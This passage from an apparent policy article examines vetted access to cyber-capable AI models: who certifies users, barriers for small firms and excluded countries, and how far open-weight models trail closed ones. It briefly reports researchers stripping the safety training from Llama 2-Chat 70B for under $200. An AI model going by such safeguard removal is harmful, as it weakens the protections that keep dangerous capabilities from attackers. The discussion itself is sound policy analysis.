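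Toh and Jain would give the job to independent bodies. National AI safety institutes would run the system within their own countries, and an international standards body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) does for internet protocols. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the standards would need legal force. Engineers adopt IETF protocols voluntarily because their equipment has to work with everyone else's, whereas a developer gains nothing similar from refusing customers.

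Published criteria, written reasons for refusals and a right of appeal would help under any of these arrangements, but examiners would still have to use judgement. They can verify a passport fairly reliably, but they have to guess whether an independent researcher will report the flaws she finds or sell them.

### Smaller firms and other countries

Large firms find it easier to prove who they are because they have compliance staff, registered offices and long client lists, while a two-person consultancy may have only a website. OpenAI does accept individuals, and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That helps a small water company that could not afford the service, but not someone who fails the checks.

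Nationality is a harder barrier. OpenAI restricts access in jurisdictions it considers high-risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names foreign defenders including NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. A hospital in an excluded country faces many of the same criminals but doesn't get the same help.

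Some of the benefit reaches excluded countries anyway. Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and the manufacturer released fixes for all its users. ENISA and its partner CERT-EU reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them. Anyone who runs that software can install the fixes. But a bank in an excluded country has no such help with programs it wrote itself.

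The chemical treaty also discriminates against outsiders, since members may not sell them Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals. A country can end this ban by joining the treaty and accepting inspections, but a company's list of high-risk jurisdictions gives the countries on it no comparable way to gain access. An international version of vetted access could provide one if it admitted any country that accepted common checks on its users.

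### Open-weight models a few months behind

Attackers can use open-weight models without applying for access, and removing the safeguards is cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that Blue's limits leave them worse equipped than attackers who use such models.

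Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the frontier by about four months. AISI puts the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks. If those gaps hold for Astra, an open model could match it between early January and early April 2027.

The gap in ability is also modest. By AISI's estimate, the length of security tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a four-month lag means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open models can (2^(4/4.7)), and a seven-month lag means tasks about 2.8 times as long. Both figures assume steady progress, and a single unusually strong open model could close the gap sooner.

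The main reply is that a few months are worth having if defenders use them. According to The Vanguard USA, GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser, which have since been patched. An open model released next spring could not use them against anyone with an up-to-date browser. A search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, covered 948 potential flaws and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per potential flaw. Defenders backed by OpenAI's money can easily afford that, but attackers could afford it too, and they need only one unpatched flaw.

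This reply also implies the restrictions should loosen over time. Once an open model can write the same exploits as Astra, refusing to write them for a defender who has not passed the checks prevents very few attacks. OpenAI could move that kind of help from Red to Blue, or from Blue to everyone, and keep the strictest checks for abilities that open models still lack.

MAIAM would forbid publication of Tier 3 weights to try to maintain the gap. This would preserve the option of withdrawing a dangerous model, which is permanently lost once its weights are published. But Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless. They expect their system to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, and say it would need regulators to cooperate across borders.

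How much a delay helps depends on what needs protecting. Browser makers can send a fix to most users within days. Hospitals and water companies may run the same equipment for a decade, and some of it will still be unpatched when an open model catches up.
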